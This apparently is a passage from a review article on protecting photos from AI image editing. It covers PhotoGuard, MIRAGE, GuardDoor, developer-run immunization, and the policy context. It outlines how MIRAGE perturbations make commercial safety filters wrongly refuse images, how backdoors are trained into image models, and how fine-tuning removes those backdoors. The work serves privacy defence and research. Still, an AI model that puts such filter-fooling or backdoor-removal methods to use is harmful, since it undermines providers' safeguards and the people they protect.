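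The gap between protected and unprotected photos that went through the same chain is a more useful figure. The protected photos consistently ended up less similar to their originals, including in the mixed chains. This is some evidence that protection can survive ordinary processing before an edit, but weaker evidence that the protective pattern survives repeated editing, because any face spoiled by the first edit is already spoiled when later edits begin.

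These results are compatible with *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, where JPEG compression weakened PhotoGuard's protection but didn't remove it. A photo that a website has only compressed may therefore keep some protection, while one that another generative model has redrawn probably keeps much less.

### Commercial editing models

Many people now edit photos with commercial services, which run on a company's servers. The owner of a photo can't compute a perturbation directly against these services' models, because that requires access to their internal workings. The owner has to compute it on an open model, and it protects the photo only if it also works on the commercial one.

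Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested whether it does. They computed PhotoGuard's perturbations against FLUX.2 Klein, an open editing model, and their examples show that its edits came out visibly degraded. They then submitted 148 immunized photos to three commercial models in June 2026. The table gives the share of edits that failed:

| Protection | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
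|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| MIRAGE | 100% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

PhotoGuard gave almost no protection. Even its low success rates may overstate its effect, because an AI judge counted every unsatisfactory edit as a success for the protection. Commercial models sometimes misunderstand a request whether or not the photo is protected, and the researchers give no failure rate for unprotected photos. Zhao and colleagues had already seen similarly weak protection in a few examples, where ChatGPT, Gemini and other services edited protected pictures about as well as unprotected ones.

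MIRAGE, the method that Nasery and colleagues propose, doesn't try to disrupt the editing model. Commercial services check each uploaded image for prohibited content before editing it, and MIRAGE makes that check fail. It looks for a perturbation that solves

max Σ_i φ_i(x + δ, T), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where T is a set of images and phrases representing prohibited content, and φ_i measures how closely the photo resembles them according to open recognition model i. The main experiments used eight such models and sexually explicit content as the target. To a person, the photo still looks like the original, but the service's filter takes it for something explicit and refuses to edit it, whatever the prompt.

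This probably transfers better because different companies' filters all screen for similar content, even if their image generators have little in common. Companies also have good reason to set their filters cautiously, since editing a harmful image can do them far more damage than refusing a harmless one. In a test on 48 photos of people, JPEG compression had no effect on the refusals, and the protection still worked about three quarters of the time after a crop like those on social media.

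However, MIRAGE does nothing against a model that runs on the manipulator's own computer without a filter, and a manipulator whose request a commercial service would refuse anyway has good reason to use such a model. Nasery and colleagues combined MIRAGE with a PhotoGuard-style perturbation to cover both cases and showed promising examples, but the photo's owner has to guess which local model the manipulator will use. Someone with access to open recognition models can also compute a change that counteracts MIRAGE. This cut refusals to about 10% or less, but it often damaged the picture.

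The stronger perturbations leave visible marks, and halving the budget lowered refusal rates to about 70–90%. Companies can also change their filters without telling anyone. Results with Grok, for example, fluctuated considerably between early and mid-June.

The filter also inconveniences the photo's owner because it blocks harmless requests along with malicious ones. Neither the owner nor a friend could use these services to brighten the immunized photo or remove a stranger from the background. The owner can edit the original file instead, but anyone who has only the shared copy can't. Other websites with similar upload filters might also mistake an innocent family photo for explicit material.

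## The proposal that AI developers run the protection

Perturbations computed on open models rarely work on commercial ones. Salman and colleagues expected a similar problem with future models, so their 2023 paper proposes that the companies that build image generators immunize photos themselves.

### The argument for a developer-run service

A photo may stay online for decades, and nobody can compute a perturbation against a model that doesn't exist yet. Some perturbations will transfer to later models by luck, but Salman and colleagues write that none will transfer perfectly. Unlike the photo's owner, a developer can decide how its next model will behave.

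They therefore propose that each developer offer an API, a service that other programs can call, to which people and social media platforms could send photos for immunization. The developer would guarantee forward compatibility, meaning that a photo immunized today stays protected against the developer's later models. To do this, it would train each new model to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular hidden pattern. Today's perturbations would serve as that pattern, so the new model would edit ordinary photos normally but fail on immunized ones. Models already on the market need no backdoor, since the developer can compute perturbations against them directly.

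The proposal partly answers the objection that a manipulator can respond after a photo has been protected. That objection assumes that the people improving the models don't care whether the protection survives, as was true of facial recognition. Gizmodo cites Emily Wenger, a developer of the photo-cloaking program Fawkes, as saying that Microsoft's Azure detected faces despite the cloaking. Microsoft had no reason to preserve the weakness that Fawkes relied on. Under the PhotoGuard proposal, the developer that makes the perturbation also builds the model, so it can keep building models that fail on the pattern already in a shared photo.

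The guarantee covers only that developer's models, though, so a manipulator can use another developer's. Salman and colleagues want policymakers to "encourage—or compel" developers, users and platforms to work together. Salman told VentureBeat that, to be effective, PhotoGuard would need versions tailored to each present and future model, and that getting enough developers to cooperate "might require some policy action". In MIT EECS' article, he suggests regulations requiring companies to protect people's data from such manipulation.

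On Gradient Science, their lab's blog, the PhotoGuard researchers wrote that they weren't suggesting people safeguard their own images and hoped that the companies providing the models would offer the service. APH Networks' *MIT's 'PhotoGuard' Prevents AI From Editing Your Images* reproduces the passage from a report by ExtremeTech. According to VentureBeat, the team also advised people against using the demonstration to immunize their photos at that stage. PhotoGuard's poor results on other companies' models are therefore evidence against using it without the developers' involvement, which the researchers didn't recommend. Those results don't show whether a developer-run version would work.

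PhotoGuard computes a different pattern for every photo, so a new model would have to recognise a whole family of patterns, including ones that weren't in its training data. The 2023 paper doesn't explain how to train a model to do this, and it reports no experiments with a backdoor. Each new model would also have to respond to the patterns from every earlier generation, so the work would grow over time.

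### Whether developers would want to

Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who co-authored the facial recognition paper behind the moves-last objection, told MIT EECS in 2023 that he thought developers had strong incentives to offer immunization and that the law might one day require it. But he called designing such protections "a hard open problem", because the mechanism a company commits to has to withstand better models that appear later. Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo raised the same worry with Gizmodo in 2022.

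The incentives look weaker than Tramèr suggests. The person editing a photo is the developer's customer, but the person in it often isn't. A developer that honours other people's immunized photos must pay to do so and may lose users to one that doesn't. Mądry told Gizmodo that all companies developing diffusion models should provide immunization, and that his team hoped to approach some of the major ones. The same article describes Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, as resisting calls for more restrictions on Stable Diffusion. This is presumably why the proposal mentions compulsion.

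### What the word "immunization" leaves out

Salman compared the method, in remarks to VentureBeat, to an immunization that lowers the risk of malicious edits. The comparison overstates the protection, because a vaccine protects a person wherever they meet the disease, while PhotoGuard protects only one copy of one photo against certain models. Someone who has already posted fifty photos gains little by immunizing the next one, since a manipulator can use any of the others or a picture that a friend took.

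A developer-run service would cover more models, but it wouldn't add the protective pattern to existing copies of a photo. Gizmodo noted that it wouldn't protect the millions of images already in collections such as LAION, a large open library of pictures for training AI. Platforms could at least immunize every new upload by default, so users wouldn't have to remember to request it.

The name could also do harm if people share pictures more freely because they think the pictures are safe. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) warns that someone who relies on an exaggerated guarantee is worse off than someone who knows the protection is fragile.

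### GuardDoor: a test of the cooperative route

*GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) implements the backdoor idea in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The owner sends a photo to the developer, who returns a copy containing a hidden trigger pattern. The developer has already trained the model's encoder to treat any image with this trigger as a plain black picture.

To make the trigger, the developer passes the photo through an autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder with no editing in between. The result looks like the original but contains faint high-frequency noise that varies with the photo's content. If every photo carried the same pattern, a manipulator could submit some pictures for protection, work out the pattern and subtract it from other people's photos. One pass takes 0.03 seconds, compared with about 12 seconds for PhotoGuard's encoder attack in the same study.

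The training adjusts the encoder f, whose parameters are θ, to minimize

d( g(f_θ(x)), x ) + α · d( f_θ(h(x)), f_θ(x_tar) )

Here x is an ordinary image, g is the model's decoder, h is the autoencoder that adds the trigger, x_tar is the black picture, and d is the L2 distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of numbers are. The first term keeps the model useful by penalising any change that encoding and decoding make to an unprotected image. The second term creates the backdoor by pulling the code of a protected image towards the code of the black picture. The encoder learned the backdoor quickly but became slightly worse at handling ordinary images, so Zeng and colleagues gave the second term half the weight of the first (α = 0.5). They did not change the decoder or the denoising network.

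They trained the encoder on 1,800 photos of celebrities and 1,800 paintings, then tested it on 400 other images. The table compares edits of protected and unprotected images by PSNR, where lower means more disruption. It also gives the AI model GPT-4o's rating of the disruption from 0 to 10.

| Processing before the edit | PhotoGuard, PSNR (dB) | GuardDoor, PSNR (dB) | PhotoGuard, GPT-4o | GuardDoor, GPT-4o |
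|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| Added noise | 19.6 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Enlarging with an AI model | 20.2 | 11.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Redrawing with a diffusion model | 20.9 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| JPEG compression | 20.7 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| IMPRESS, a purifier for protected images | 21.0 | 15.5 | 4.1 | 7.2 |

By both scores, GuardDoor disrupted edits more after the most damaging processing than PhotoGuard did with no processing. On SSIM, where lower is better, PhotoGuard did slightly better in one case, after JPEG compression (0.567 against 0.572). But SSIM seems to be a poor guide here. Without processing, the two methods had similar SSIM scores (0.521 for GuardDoor and 0.569 for PhotoGuard), even though GPT-4o rated GuardDoor's pictures as almost completely obscured and PhotoGuard's as moderately disrupted.

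The comparison is uneven by design. PhotoGuard has to disrupt an unaltered model, while GuardDoor relies on a model that its developer has trained to fail on protected images. The results therefore show that a developer's cooperation can add a lot of protection.

These results are less informative about the forgeries that motivated PhotoGuard. Zeng and colleagues had the model redraw whole pictures and left editing with masks to future work, so they didn't test the case where a manipulator keeps a face and replaces everything around it. Faces from a collection outside the training data were also less secure. IMPRESS raised the PSNR for these faces from 8.7 to 18.8 dB, close to PhotoGuard's level on the main test set.

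The models that enlarged and redrew the images have their own autoencoders, which may have added new noise similar to the trigger. This could also explain the trigger's resistance to redrawing, and it would fit the table, in which GuardDoor withstood these two processes better than it withstood JPEG compression or IMPRESS. If so, the encoder may respond to autoencoder noise in general, and unprotected pictures could trigger the same response.

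Zeng and colleagues made the trigger with Stable Diffusion 2.1's own autoencoder. Every picture the model generates passes through the same decoder, so it may contain much the same noise. Someone who generates a landscape and then asks the model to add a boat might get a black rectangle. The researchers checked that the new encoder still handled ordinary photos and paintings almost as before, but they didn't test pictures that had already been through the autoencoder. Since that autoencoder is public, anyone could also add the trigger to a picture they don't own and make it harder for others to edit.

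GuardDoor doesn't test forward compatibility either. Zeng and colleagues trained one model to recognise one kind of trigger. To test the promise in the 2023 proposal, a developer would have to protect photos for one model and then train a successor with a different architecture to fail at editing those photos.

### When users can download the model

A backdoor also restricts only people who use the altered model. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was public long before GuardDoor, and anyone with the original encoder can put it back into the model. The scheme could work only for a new model that the developer never releases in unprotected form.

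Kang and colleagues studied that situation in October 2026. They again used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and pretended that the original encoder was unavailable. They used the artwork-protection tool Mist for the trigger, which made the experiment closer to the original proposal to plant perturbations that people already use. They limited the changes to 2 levels out of 255, an eighth of PhotoGuard's limit.

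The researchers measured protection with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. A higher score means that the edits of the protected and unprotected paintings differed more. The score was 0.225 on the unaltered model and 0.751 after the researchers trained the model to respond to Mist's pattern. A developer can therefore make a model respond strongly to a very faint pattern from an outside tool, which is encouraging for the 2023 proposal.

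The protection was easy to remove. Anyone with the model and the protection tool can make pairs of clean and protected images, then retrain the encoder to treat both versions alike. One round of retraining on a small set of paintings brought the score down to 0.121. This is lower than the score on the unaltered model, probably because the retrained encoder had also learned to ignore Mist's ordinary effect.

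Kang and colleagues tried to harden the model by simulating this retraining while they trained it. They minimized

L(θ) = L_pres(θ) + λ · L_meta(ψ)

where θ stands for the model's current parameters and ψ for the parameters after a simulated attempt at removal. The first term preserves the protection and the quality of ordinary images now, and the second does so after the attempt. The length of the simulation turned out to be decisive:

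| Model | Protection at release | Protection after 20 rounds of retraining | Fidelity on ordinary images (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 |
| Hardened with short simulations | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 |
| Hardened with long simulations | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 |

A simulation of three to five updates covers only the beginning of a real attempt, so the model learned to resist only the beginning. The longer simulation kept most of the protection but would make the model worse for every user. In the last column, 25.7 dB instead of 30.9 means that ordinary images differed from the original model's output by about 1.8 times as much.

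The hardened result is also less reliable than it looks in the table. A second training run kept a score of only 0.495, and nobody tried a removal method designed for the hardened model. Kang and colleagues describe their result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

If a model runs only on a company's servers, the company doesn't need the backdoor. It could look for the hidden pattern in each upload and refuse the request, without affecting the model's quality. The backdoor has a clear advantage over this check when people run the model on their own computers, but it is also weakest there, because those people can retrain the model or choose another one.

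*VETO* (2026) instead argues that owners need protection that doesn't depend on whoever runs the editing model. Its perturbation spreads the model's attention more evenly across the source photo, which makes it harder for the model to carry details into the edited picture. The owner doesn't have to guess the manipulator's instruction. However, unknown models remain a problem, and they were the reason for involving developers.

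### What companies and lawmakers have done instead

No major AI developer or photo platform is publicly known to have launched an immunization service that promises forward compatibility. The best evidence on adoption is indirect. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed protections that owners add to images and found no evidence of sustained practical use for any of those against AI editing. Of the 29 methods they list, they classify 19 as being at the laboratory stage and 10 as tested with outside systems or people. They give PhotoGuard the lowest grade for transfer, resistance to processing and readiness. The survey doesn't rule out a private trial at a company, but a public service on the scale that Salman and colleagues imagined would probably be publicly known.

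Companies have relied more on refusal filters, which block an edit if they classify the request or the picture as prohibited. OpenAI already used them in 2022, when it again let people upload faces to DALL·E. According to Gizmodo, the company said it had ways to stop users from putting those faces in sexual or violent scenes, and it asked them not to upload pictures of people without consent. A filter can often detect a sexual image, but it can't determine from the pixels whether the person in an ordinary portrait has agreed to the edit, and a fake wedding photo may not break any content rule. Nasery and colleagues' method, MIRAGE, gets round this limitation by making an innocent photo look prohibited to the filter.

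Filters also depend on whoever runs the model. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of Hugging Face, concluded that the platform enables non-consensual intimate images.

Watermarks and provenance records, which document where an image came from, can help identify a fake but don't prevent someone from making it. Zhang and colleagues therefore class provenance as evidence to use after an image has been misused.

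Lawsuits also come only after an image has been misused, and the prominent ones have been more about training models than editing images. Zhang and colleagues cite the lawsuits by artists and Getty Images against Stability AI over the use of their work. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training material and respect machine-readable copyright reservations. These requirements don't prevent malicious edits or punish the people who make them.

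The rule on copyright reservations resembles the PhotoGuard proposal in that an owner attaches a signal to a work and the law requires developers to respect it. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to the editing of personal photos. An ordinary digital label would be enough for developers willing to comply, although someone who wants to manipulate a photo could remove the label more easily than a pattern in the pixels.
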